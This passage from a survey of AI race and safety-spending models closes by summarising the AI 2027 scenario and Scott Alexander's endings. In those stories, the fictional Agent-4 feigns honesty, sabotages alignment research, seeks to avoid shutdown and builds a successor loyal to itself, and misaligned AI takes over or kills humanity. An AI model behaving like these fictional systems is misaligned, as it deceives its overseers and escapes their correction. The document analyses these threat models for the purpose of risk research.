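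Luck usually makes the race safer, since countries have less reason to skip precautions when doing so probably won't decide the outcome. It can also reverse the finding that public information is riskier than private information. In one simulation with high enmity, public information is riskier only when m is above about 6. Below that, the main effect of learning who is ahead is that weak countries stop taking risks. The race is still at least as safe when countries don't know even their own capability as when each knows only its own.

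Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the United States, thinking it was behind, hurried to build more missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This shows a country can race because it wrongly believes it is losing, though building missiles quickly isn't the same as skipping safety tests.

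In another version of the model, the loser's precautions also matter, as they would if both countries ran dangerous tests during the race. Each country then bears the full burden of its precautions but gets only part of the benefit. With e = 1, μ = 1 and no luck or information, the risk of disaster rises from 50% when only the winner's safety counts to 75% when both countries' safety counts equally.

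*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) turns the single choice into a race over time. Two countries gradually learn about a technology, and in each period they can deploy it or wait. A country that deploys can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better. A country that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it without risk.

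In this model, making the technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one example with fairly low enmity, both countries deploy their most powerful versions at every stage if the chance of this causing a disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the country that is behind waits. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and if the other country catches up, both deploy weaker versions. Safety research that lowers the danger from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the total risk by removing both countries' reason to wait. Lowering the danger much further would reduce the total risk again.

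A close race can also be safer than an unequal one, the opposite of the original model's result for public information. According to the summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is behind waits to catch up if enmity is moderate or its technology is weak. Catching up would let it get the same performance from a version it understood better. But if enmity is high and its technology is good enough to win, it gambles on the version it has. More enmity never reduces the risk in either Stafford and colleagues' model or Armstrong and colleagues'.

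Experiments with people support the idea that falling behind makes developers reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, and unsafe choices raised their risk of a setback. Appetite for risk did not fully explain their behaviour, which also depended on their early choices, their opponent's actions and fear of falling behind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) finds that leading language models follow more extreme policies than people do in the same kind of race. In the two-player version, a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, and only a winner can suffer the setback. Players could hurt only themselves, so the experiments are weak evidence of how people would act if a mistake could kill everyone.

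### Whether a bigger danger stops the race

Many people expect developers to slow down if the possible disaster is bad enough. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they won't. Suppose AI is worth V to whoever deploys it first, costs I to deploy, and works safely with probability π. Otherwise both sides lose D. If the loser of the race gets nothing from a success, the expected payoffs are

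first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a developer compares them. With π = 0.5 and I = 10, each developer wants to be first whenever V is above 20, whether D is 100 or 1,000. But deploying has a positive expected value only if V is above 120 when D is 100, or above 1,020 when D is 1,000. Tan calls the range between 20 and this higher threshold the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

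A developer who thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If D is 1,000 and the developer believes its own AI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 45% chance, deploying first reduces its expected loss from disaster by 50. That is more than the cost of deployment, so it would deploy first even if it expected the AI to be worth nothing. If both developers think they are the more careful one, each will believe that racing to deploy first lowers the risk of disaster.

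Tan proposes making developers liable for disasters or having them share the prize. If the loser gets 40% of the AI's value, developers in the example above start to race when that value reaches 100 instead of 20. If they split the value equally, neither gains by going first. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses Armstrong and colleagues' model to study a similar remedy, in which companies promise to share any enormous profits.

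The cancellation depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy the AI anyway and that it will be equally dangerous whoever does. Under that assumption, a developer who waits gives up the prize without making anyone safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the disaster also harms everyone, but a runner-up that wants to win has to make the AI more dangerous, so the size of the danger does affect its choice. Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which developers decide whether to race at all. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment is larger than the advantage of going first.

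Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also find that danger can deter companies. They built their model in response to calls in September 2026 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and others for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI down so that safety research can catch up. Two companies continuously choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. While the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, both face an ongoing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

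Suppose developing AI at full speed makes a company's own profits grow by 20% a year and reduces its rival's by 10% a year, and safety research advances at half that speed. If both companies race, their profits grow by 10% a year, which is 5 percentage points more than if both keep pace with safety research. If the hazard rate is constant and below 5%, they can't sustain a permanent agreement to go slowly. Between 5% and 10%, either racing or going slowly can be stable, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Above 10%, going slowly is still stable but racing isn't, because a company in the lead would rather slow down for a while, even if its rival doesn't.

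This gives some hope that self-interested companies could restrain themselves, but only if safety research isn't already far behind. If it is, the leader in this model would lose too much by waiting for it to catch up, so it keeps racing. The companies also have to recognise the danger, which they may underestimate.

Restraint is harder when a company can develop AI in secret for some time before its rival notices and responds. With the same numbers and a discount rate of 15%, a hazard rate of 5.5% allows the companies to go slowly together only if progress stays hidden for less than about a year. At a hazard rate of 7%, the limit is a little under five years. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information about rivals can be dangerous because teams choose once and can't react. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond when a rival speeds up, so transparency helps to deter cheating. Companies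 that release new AI models every few months are probably closer to the second case.

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) assume that developers copy whatever has worked for others instead of calculating the best response. An unsafe developer works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and always beats it, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. Two safe developers racing each other share the prize, as do two unsafe ones.

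In a short race for a large prize, developers are all better off if everyone is safe when the chance of disaster from unsafe development is above 33%, because the extra speed no longer makes up for the losses. But safe development spreads only if that chance is above 78%. Against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe, an unsafe developer wins three quarters of the prize on average, and a safe one wins a quarter. The unsafe developer is also faster, so it earns 4.5 times as much per round if it avoids disaster. A developer therefore earns more by being safe only if the chance of avoiding disaster while unsafe is below 1/4.5, or 22%.

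Han and colleagues conclude that regulation is useful when the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%, unnecessary above that range, and harmful below it. In long races, where income along the way matters more than the final prize, they find that unsafe developers do less well and that risk-taking should be encouraged under some conditions. The results also hold if the disaster harms competitors. But Han and colleagues measure welfare by developers' average payoffs, so a 30% chance of losing everything is acceptable if the work goes 1.5 times as fast. That standard may be reasonable for failed products, but it cannot be used to decide how much extinction risk a society should accept.

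### Joining a race to a growth model

Race models and growth models each leave out most of what the other includes. The model by Armstrong and colleagues has a single winner and no economy or dates. It can't be used to work out when the race will end, how much richer AI would make people, or how investment affects each team's capability. Growth models such as GATE cover these things but have a single planner and no rivals. Some race models include more of the economy. Fudenberg and Koh's has time, profits and two companies that both stay in business, but no workers, households or investment.

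To join the two kinds of model, a researcher would have to replace the planner with several developers, each with its own budget and goals. The growth model could then calculate each developer's lead from its computing power and algorithms, instead of drawing capabilities at random. It could also estimate how much the loser would get, which is part of what enmity measures. The researcher would also have to let developers choose between speed and safety, and find a path on which none of them wants to change its plans. This is much harder than finding the best path for one planner, and several paths may meet that condition, with very different risks.

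The combined model could be useful because its two parts affect each other. Suppose complete safety would delay a developer by 12 months, and the leader is three months ahead, which is a lead of 0.25 on the scale that Armstrong and colleagues use. With e = 1 and public information, the leader spends only three months on safety, and the chance of disaster is 75%. If AI makes safety research ten times faster, complete safety takes about five weeks, so the leader can finish it and still be ahead. A growth model could estimate that speed-up and how the lead changes during takeoff.

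At least one paper, the draft bachelor's thesis *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), adds a race to Jones's model of growth and extinction risk. Two teams each choose how long to run a dangerous AI, and the team whose starting lead plus running time is greater wins. The loser gets only part of the winner's consumption.

Currie uses the numbers from Jones's example with logarithmic welfare, in which the planner runs the AI for 40 years and humanity has a 67% chance of surviving. In the race, the loser gets 30% less consumption than the winner, and the leader starts with an advantage worth 1.8 years of running the AI. To win, the runner-up would have to add about 1.8 percentage points of extinction risk. It would accept that risk until a year of life is worth about 20 years of consumption, compared with 6 today. The leader therefore keeps running the AI until people are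 rich enough to value life that highly, which takes about 140 years. By then, consumption is around a million times higher and the chance of survival is 25%. If the leader's advantage were worth 3.6 years or more, it could stop after 40 years, as the planner does.

These figures are hard to take literally, since a leader would hardly run a dangerous machine for another century to make its rival cautious. Currie also doubts that deterrence would work this way, and expects the rising danger of racing to matter more. But the example shows how much a model with a single planner can leave out, because the two cases have the same technology and preferences and differ only in whether there is a rival.

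In Currie's other model, developers spend on computing power, which determines when powerful AI arrives, and on safety. Competition makes the AI arrive sooner and raises the risk of disaster. The leader can discourage its rival by spending more on computing power, or by spending more on safety, which makes losing less frightening to the rival. But the economy doesn't grow until the AI arrives, so the model lacks the feedback loop central to most growth models.

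Even a race model with that loop would need a rule for how precautions reduce the chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume the chance is 1 − s, and Currie assumes a different formula. Competition can explain why developers would take too few precautions without showing how dangerous their AI would then be.

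## Safety spending and alignment taxes as model variables

To include precautions in a model, a researcher has to decide what they cost and how much danger they remove. One approach treats safety as something society buys: a share of output goes to safety, and the hazard rate falls as that share rises. The other treats safety as a handicap, so that an aligned AI does less work than an unaligned one with the same computing power. In GATE, safety spending would be a sixth item in the planner's budget. A handicap would change the amount of work on an automated task to

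Tᵢ = Lᵢ + (1 − τ)Nᵢ

where τ is the alignment tax. With a tax of 20%, a hundred AI workers do the work of eighty. GATE's planner would refuse to pay for safety in either form unless the modeller also added a risk for it to reduce.

### What a lower risk is worth

American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they set safety rules. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. That is more than the United States produces per person in a year, which is about $85,000.

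*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) builds a model on this arithmetic. Jones asked when to stop AI in his earlier paper, but here he assumes that people will build it. The $100,000 is a total, so if the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people could spread the cost at very roughly 5 to 10% of income a year. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, though he doesn't argue that this was the right amount.

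Safety spending rarely removes a whole risk, so the model needs a rule for when to stop. Jones's planner spends until

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Here x is safety spending, c is what remains for consumption, and δ(x) is the chance that AI causes extinction at the end of a period of, say, ten years. V is the welfare people can expect afterwards if they survive, and β discounts it. The left side is the welfare lost by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of survival.

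About 340 million people live in the United States. If they value their lives at $10 million each, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth $3.4 billion to them. Under the rule, they should keep spending as long as the next one-in-a-million reduction costs less than that.

### How much Jones's model recommends

Jones's baseline has a 1% extinction risk, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. If society spends z years' worth of GDP in total, then

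extinction risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 2^(−z)

With a relative risk aversion of 2 and no value placed on future generations, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk lowers the optimal share to 8.3%, and doubling it raises the share to 23.2%. The share is 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5% if people care about a future generation as large as the present one.

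Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values, including an extinction risk between 0 and 2%. Recommended safety spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the simulations. In 33% it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

These shares look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. The baseline plan costs about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 per person, and lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only $33,000. The mismatch arises because the equation uses ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk but only one year to calculate the cost.

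If the equation counts all ten years of cost, the best baseline share is zero, and most of the simulations would probably also give zero. The corrected share is large again if extinction risk is higher, reaching 8.3% at a risk of 5% and 15.8% at a risk of 10%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so readers who trust that survey can still accept shares as large as his.

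### What the world spends now

Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the right amount of safety spending is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of mostly philanthropic funders, lists grants of roughly $550 million in 2025 and expects about $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting. The 2026 figure is about 0.006% of American GDP.

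The digest leaves out governments and the AI companies' own safety work, which may be of similar size. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how the company allocates its computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research in one week of July 2026.

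Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to the economist Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). At that rate, if research took between half and three quarters of the total, safety's 6% share of research computing would come to between $700 million and $1 billion a year. This estimate excludes salaries, which matter because safety research usually needs less computing power than training the most advanced AI, according to Anthropic in the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026).

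Doubling the philanthropic total would cost another $1.8 billion a year. By the rule above, a year of the extra spending would be worth the money to Americans now alive if it lowered the risk of extinction by about one in two million, so the case for spending more doesn't depend on Jones's percentages.

### The missing measurement

Nobody can show that the money would meet even that seemingly low bar, because nobody has measured how much risk each dollar or unit of computing power devoted to safety removes. Jones assumed, without data on safety research, that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half the removable risk. The table shows what happens if spending is a tenth as effective or ten times as effective, with his other values unchanged.

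| Effectiveness of spending | Removable risk that one year's GDP eliminates | Best share of GDP, Jones's equation | Best share of GDP, counting all ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of baseline | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Baseline | 50% | 15.8% | 0% |
| Ten times baseline | 99.9% | 5% | 2% |

In Jones's equation, the share worth spending on safety rises and then falls as spending becomes more effective. The share is low at both extremes because very ineffective spending isn't worth even the first dollar, while a small amount of very effective spending removes nearly all the risk that money can remove. The baseline happens to be close to the peak, so no other level of effectiveness would justify spending much more than 16%.

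The best level of spending also depends on how quickly returns diminish. In Jones's formula, the first billion dollars removes only slightly more risk than the second. If the cheapest and most useful work comes first, some spending is worthwhile even when the average dollar does little. Jones makes a rough calculation of this kind, assuming that spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. Counting ten years of costs, the best share is about 0.18% of GDP, or $56 billion a year. If spending is ten times less effective, this falls to about $6 billion, which is still more than the funders in the digest expect to give.

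Computing power has the same problem. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, also by Gan, considers a rule that caps the chance of catastrophe at about 1% a month. In its scenario, safety research has to make the most advanced AI about 57 times less dangerous to meet the cap. With all computing power devoted to safety, this takes at least 17 months if the research is as productive as the scenario assumes. If the research is a tenth as productive, this takes 14 years. The productivity assumed in the scenario comes from the AI Futures Project's judgment about how much a safety regime would help, not from an experiment.

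### The alignment tax

The idea of an alignment tax began as a claim about time, in Yudkowsky's 2017 essay "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time" (an AGI is an AI as generally capable as a person). Christiano popularised the term in *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), a talk he gave in August 2019. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* lists the talk as the first recorded use and notes that he credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Christiano had in mind someone who has to choose between an AI that robustly tries to do what they want and one that is more competent.

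LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* counts extra developer time, extra computing power and lost performance as part of the tax, not only money. If the tax is zero, an aligned AI is as good as an unaligned one, so nobody gains by using the unaligned one. If the tax is 100%, the aligned AI is useless.

According to the EA Forum's *alignment tax*, Christiano distinguishes between getting developers to pay the tax and reducing it, either by advancing methods that are easy to align or by making existing methods easier to align. In a model, reducing the tax would connect the two variables, because safety spending now would lower τ later.

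### A single loss and a lasting one

A takeoff model can express the tax as a delay. In slides on safety spending, Jones puts the combined growth of computing power and algorithms at about tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer that gives up a share τ of its effective compute once falls behind by

delay in years = log₁₀(1/(1 − τ))

For τ = 20%, the delay is 0.097 years, or about five weeks. It rises to 3.6 months for τ = 50% and a year for τ = 90%. For a given τ, the delay stays the same over time because effective compute keeps rising at the same rate from a lower starting point.

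A lasting tax on research causes a longer delay because it slows growth itself. Suppose progress is proportional to research effort, and safety rules take 20% of that effort every year. Effective compute then grows about 6.3-fold a year instead of tenfold. Crossing the 10,000-fold gap in Davidson's takeoff model would take five years instead of four, so the delay grows from five weeks to a year. In a model like GATE, slower progress also leaves less output to reinvest.

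The delay is shorter if extra research has diminishing returns and computing power keeps growing anyway. In Gan's model, a company has to quadruple its research effort to double its speed, and computing power doubles every six months. A company that halves its research effort throughout an 18-month takeoff finishes 4.1 months late, compared with 7.5 months if computing power doesn't grow.

In Gan's model, safety work causes no delay if its computing power comes from customers' share rather than from capabilities research. Gan starts with a company that uses 50% of its computing power for capabilities research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers, and that has a 75% chance of losing control of AI. Raising safety's share to 14.8% by reducing customers' share lowers the chance to 58%. Using more of the same total computing power for safety early on lowers it to 51%, because knowledge gained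 early protects against everything that comes later.

Taking computing power for safety research from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time, but it also exposes people to each generation of AI for longer. With Gan's assumed productivity for safety research, the extra time matters more, so each unit of computing power taken from capabilities research removes about 25% more danger than a unit taken from customers. If safety research is only a tenth as productive, the longer exposure matters more, and taking computing power from customers removes more danger. How much computing power to move to safety research, and which of the two to take it from, therefore both depend on a productivity that has not been measured.

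### Taxes and subsidies in a race

A tax can also change what competitors do. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study a race in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning depends on its performance relative to its rivals'. Its safety is

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

where Xₛ is the computing power it uses for safety, p is its performance, and A and α determine how productive safety work is. The chance that it avoids causing a disaster is s/(1 + s). The size of the safety tax is θ: when it is high, better performance makes an AI much harder to keep safe.

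Suppose safety and performance each improve with the square root of the computing power they get, and s starts at 4, which gives an 80% chance of avoiding disaster. Computing power then becomes cheaper, and a developer uses four times as much on each. If θ = 0, s doubles and the chance rises to 89%. If θ = 1, s and the chance stay the same. If θ = 2, s halves and the chance falls to 67%.

Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, more expensive computing power makes the race safer only if θ is above the ratio of α to β, which is 1 in this example. Here β measures how strongly performance responds to computing power. Jones suggests taxing the chips used for AI to fund safety research. If θ is low, the tax by itself would make developers less safe, and the research would have to offset that loss before it produced any net gain in safety.

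A small subsidy to one developer can also backfire by pushing its rival to cut corners on safety. A very large one makes the race safe, because the rival can no longer compete and the winner can be careful without risking its lead. When θ is fairly high, a given subsidy does more good if it goes to the developer that is better at improving performance, because a bigger lead puts less pressure on the likely winner.

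In this model, subsidising the more safety-conscious developer works reliably only under narrow conditions. Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it thinks safety is expensive to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising that developer is better than subsidising its rival when the rival thinks safety is trivially easy. When their views are closer, the subsidy can do more harm than good.

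Jensen and colleagues reached these results by solving the model for many sets of values, so the results are not proven to hold in general. The "very large subsidy" result also assumes that a developer gains nothing from better performance once it is sure to win. A company that earns more from a more powerful AI would have a reason to keep improving performance even then.

### When the tax is negative

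Some safety work makes AI more useful. Jensen and colleagues allow θ to be negative, and give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they weren't safe. In the numerical example above, if θ is −1, quadrupling computing power quadruples s and raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 80% to 94%. Raising the price of computing power would then be a mistake.

A negative tax also removes the reason to skip precautions. If a safety technique raises effective compute by 20%, its developer gets ahead by about four weeks, and rivals will want to copy it. But dangerous abilities also arrive about four weeks sooner. The technique reduces total risk only if it removes more danger than the lost month of preparation would have. Developers also have this incentive only to fix faults that make the AI less useful, and a hidden plan to take over may not be one of them.

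Gan finds that whether safety research also advances capabilities can matter more to a regulator than how productive the research is. He tests 13 versions of how safety research might work, with a regulator who has to fix each use's share of computing power before knowing which version is true. When safety work doesn't advance capabilities, the chance of catastrophe under the regulator's chosen shares is within 0.15 percentage points of the chance under the best fixed shares he tested. When it does, the gap can reach 5.9 points, because safety work then takes less away from customers and the regulator could have given it a larger share. Even with a good choice of shares, the chance of catastrophe is 99% in the version where the danger continues after takeoff ends.

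## The case for writing takeover and slowdown branches by hand

Scenario writers don't need a formula for how much an alignment tax improves safety to depict a developer deciding whether to accept one. They take the dates and the pace of progress from a takeoff model, then decide for themselves whether the AI is misaligned, who notices and what people do about it.

The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025, along with forecasts of computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. In one of its two endings, AI kills humanity in 2030, and in the other, people stay in control and start to settle the solar system.

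### How the forecasts shaped the story

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", a stricter milestone than the Automated Coder in the group's later model. To meet it, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The estimate is based partly on METR's measurements of AI's "time horizon", the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

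In March 2025 the time horizon was 15 minutes at 80% reliability. Lifland's median guess was that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years, or about 20,000 working hours, which is a little over 16 doublings away. AI would reach that horizon in about six years if every doubling takes four and a half months, or in about three if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Lifland gave each of these possibilities a 45% chance, and the simulation then moved the date earlier to account for AI's help with research.

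Lifland's two models gave median arrival dates of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. After accounting for factors outside the models, Lifland put the median at 2030, Jurkovic at 2028, and a group of professional forecasters at 2033. The superhuman coder in the story arrives in March 2027, earlier than all three adjusted medians, though 2027 was among the most likely years in every model.

The story has this early date partly because of when the team began writing. In early 2024, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could do essentially all human work was 2027. His median then moved later, but changing the story to match would have meant rewriting much of it. Lifland told AXRP that the timelines forecast mostly explained the team's reasoning, and that the team did not take the story's dates from it.

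The takeoff forecast had more influence, because it helped the writers decide how far apart to place the milestones. For each step, the forecasters estimated how long people would take without AI's help, then divided by how much AI would speed them up. A step that would take people three years takes about seven months if AI makes research five times faster. In the race ending, AI surpasses people at all AI research in August 2027 and becomes superintelligent in December.

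Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast assumes that no government or company deliberately slows AI down, so the timelines simulation can't help anyone judge how likely a slowdown is or what it would achieve. The assumption doesn't contradict the slowdown ending, which begins after the superhuman coder has arrived.

### Where the story splits

By September 2027, OpenBrain relies on an AI system called Agent-4 for most of its research. Its training mainly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and rewarded honesty only where somebody could check it, so Agent-4 has learned to look honest while pursuing its own aims. These are to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. Agent-4 plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself.

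OpenBrain uses an older AI system, Agent-3, to test Agent-4. Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to Agent-4's network makes it better at some alignment research, as if Agent-4 had been devoting some of its ability to sabotaging the work. Tests of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover surprisingly often. OpenBrain's alignment researchers describe their concerns in a memo, but the evidence is inconclusive, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. After a whistleblower leaks the memo, a committee of company leaders and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

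In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Quick fixes make the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5. Officials come to depend on Agent-5's advice, and it directs the building of a robot economy that no longer needs people. Agent-5 and China's AI, which is also misaligned, then agree to create a joint successor that both governments believe will keep the peace. In 2030 this successor kills humanity with biological weapons.

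In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them telling contradictory lies and shut the system down. They replace it with Safer-1, which has to reason in English that people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and this heavy alignment tax causes OpenBrain to lose its lead. To compensate, the American government forces OpenBrain's domestic rivals to sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. By January 2028 the researchers have an aligned successor, and superintelligence arrives in April.

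Takeoff, measured from the superhuman coder, lasts 9 months in the race ending and 13 in the slowdown ending, so the slowdown delays superintelligence by only four months. The earlier calculation linking takeoff length to alignment failure would give failure rates of 84% and 78% for these lengths, assuming no help from AI. Nearly all the difference between the endings comes from what the writers decided would happen to alignment research after the vote.

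### Where the misalignment came from

The team based Agent-4's motive on its forecast of AI goals. Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote out several hypotheses about what advanced AI might want and used the one it thought most likely in the story. In this hypothesis, AI first seeks things like knowledge, resources and influence because they help with its tasks, and later wants them for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving this outcome a probability of perhaps 10 or 20%.

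The list also included several kinds of aligned AI, such as one that would follow the company's written rules and one that would have the goals its developers intended. A list like this can show which failures are conceivable and how training might produce them, but the team didn't use it to estimate the probability that alignment would fail. According to Lifland, misalignment was simply the team's median view at the start, and the list of goals was the closest the team came to examining that view.

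In the slowdown ending, the writers assume that alignment is hard but that researchers can solve it in about three months once they can read an AI's reasoning. The researchers try many ways of training Safer-1 and compare what each was supposed to teach with what the AI thinks. Each aligned AI then helps oversee a more powerful one. The writers say the ending makes optimistic technical assumptions, and the story's researchers are still unsure whether their superintelligence is aligned when they go ahead with it.

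The table shows where some of the story's main claims came from. "Simulated" claims come from a model's output, "estimated" claims from a separate forecast or a stated probability, and "authored" claims from the writers' judgment about the plot.

| Claim in the story | Origin | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A superhuman coder arrives in 2027 | Simulated | One of the likeliest years in the timelines models |
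| Superintelligence can follow within a year | Simulated | Takeoff model, with speed-ups set by surveys and judgment |
| OpenBrain has a fifth of the world's AI computing power | Estimated | Forecast of computing power |
| AI comes to want knowledge and power for their own sake | Estimated | Likeliest of several hypotheses, at perhaps 10–20% |
| A committee sees warning signs and splits 6–4 | Authored | Writers' judgment |
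| Researchers align a new AI in about three months | Authored | Assumption that the writers call optimistic |
| AI kills humanity in 2030 | Authored | Writers' judgment |

The simulated claims also contain a lot of judgment, but a reader can change an input to the timelines model and see how the date changes, which isn't possible for the committee's vote.

### What the authors say about the endings

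*AI 2027* says that its race ending, which came first, was written by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming for any particular outcome. The slowdown ending goes back to the committee's vote and describes what would most likely have to happen for people to stay in control. The race ending is therefore a best guess, while the slowdown ending is closer to a conditional forecast. *AI 2027* favors slowing down but doesn't recommend either ending as a plan.

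Lifland told AXRP that the team included a second ending partly to show what success might look like, and partly because it worried that a single ending would make it seem more confident than it was. The team also tried for a while to write a good ending in which people had much longer to solve alignment, but couldn't make the politics believable. The published good ending works only if a few months are enough to solve alignment.

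*Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, praises the scenario but calls the race ending the only realistic one. It says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". The scenario's authors describe that ending more mildly, but they also give readers little reason to treat the two endings as equally likely.

Even the race ending is less of a prediction than it looks. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%, and says many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. He thinks keeping people alive would require very little of such an AI. Someone who gave takeover a 70% chance, and extinction after a takeover a 45% chance, would put extinction at about 32%, so they could think takeover likely without expecting everyone to die, as they do in the race ending.

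### Earlier endings for Davidson's model

The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the AI 2027 team's drafts in a livelier style, had already sketched several endings in 2023 for the world described in Davidson's takeoff report. He did so after talking with people involved in the report, including Kokotajlo. In the report's world, people hand over large parts of the economy to millions of roughly human-level AI systems within a few years, and no single system gets far ahead of the rest.

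In Alexander's good ending, AI stays obedient throughout. Alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and millions of people get assistants as capable as the smartest humans. Science speeds up until physical experiments and construction become the bottleneck. Eventually AI could build weapons that nobody understands, but by then people have asked obedient AI systems to find a way to defuse the danger, and it works.

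The most natural story to attach to a growth model is one in which AI keeps working for its owners, because the equations assume that it does. This story keeps the focus on economics and doesn't require the writer to invent a disaster. But the writer has to make explicit two assumptions that a growth model can leave unstated. AI must obey people even when they can no longer check its work, and it must find a defence against any dangerous technology it makes possible.

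In another of Alexander's endings, AI systems want something slightly different from human flourishing. Luckily for people, there are so many AI factions with different goals that they find it useful to keep the existing laws and markets. People end up poor and with little power, but the law still protects them. Alexander reported that Kokotajlo gave something like this about a 5% chance of working.

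In the bad ending, the factions have no such use for people. Alexander compares humanity to Native Americans who invited European armies into their local wars. Each group could see the danger, but refusing help would have meant losing to a rival who accepted it. Countries and companies might likewise keep handing work to AI systems they don't fully trust until they depend on them completely, and people could lose control without any AI openly rebelling.

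Davidson's simulation would produce the same rapid growth in all three endings, at least until the AI systems stopped working for people. Kokotajlo helped with both sets of stories, but their bad endings are quite different, and the takeoff models are compatible with either. In Alexander's version, people lose out to many competing AI systems, while in *AI 2027* the copies of one system act together and deceive their developer.

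Other writers build their branches around different uncertainties. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete. In part of one storyline, major incidents "remain rare" even as more capable AI spreads into areas such as cybersecurity.

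### A slowdown written as advice

The AI Futures Project returned to the slowdown branch in July 2026 with AI 2040, a scenario in which America and China agree to a ten-year delay. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Thomas Larsen, who worked on both scenarios, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wants development to take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

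In the story, misalignment is a problem people can solve given enough time. The two governments ban runaway AI self-improvement and check each other's compliance. Researchers then spend most of the 2030s on alignment. Alignment becomes a mature science in 2038, people begin to trust AI in 2039, and they hand over control in 2040. In the slowdown ending of the earlier story, OpenBrain's researchers had about three months to find a method that worked.

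The economy would still change quickly during this slowdown. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) reports that only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s in the scenario. According to a footnote that one reader quoted under the AI Futures Project's announcement, world output in the group's economic model grows about 200-fold during the decade, an average of 70% a year. As before, the growth comes from a model, and the writers add the treaty and the date when alignment starts to work.

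Kokotajlo told the legal website Lawfare that AI 2040 is deliberately a bit optimistic about the choices people make, and Alexander (2026) calls it a wish list in *Introducing Plan A*. This may explain why the group could write the long slowdown that it had failed to write before. In the earlier story, every decision had to be a plausible forecast, but in AI 2040 governments can make better decisions than the writers expect of them.

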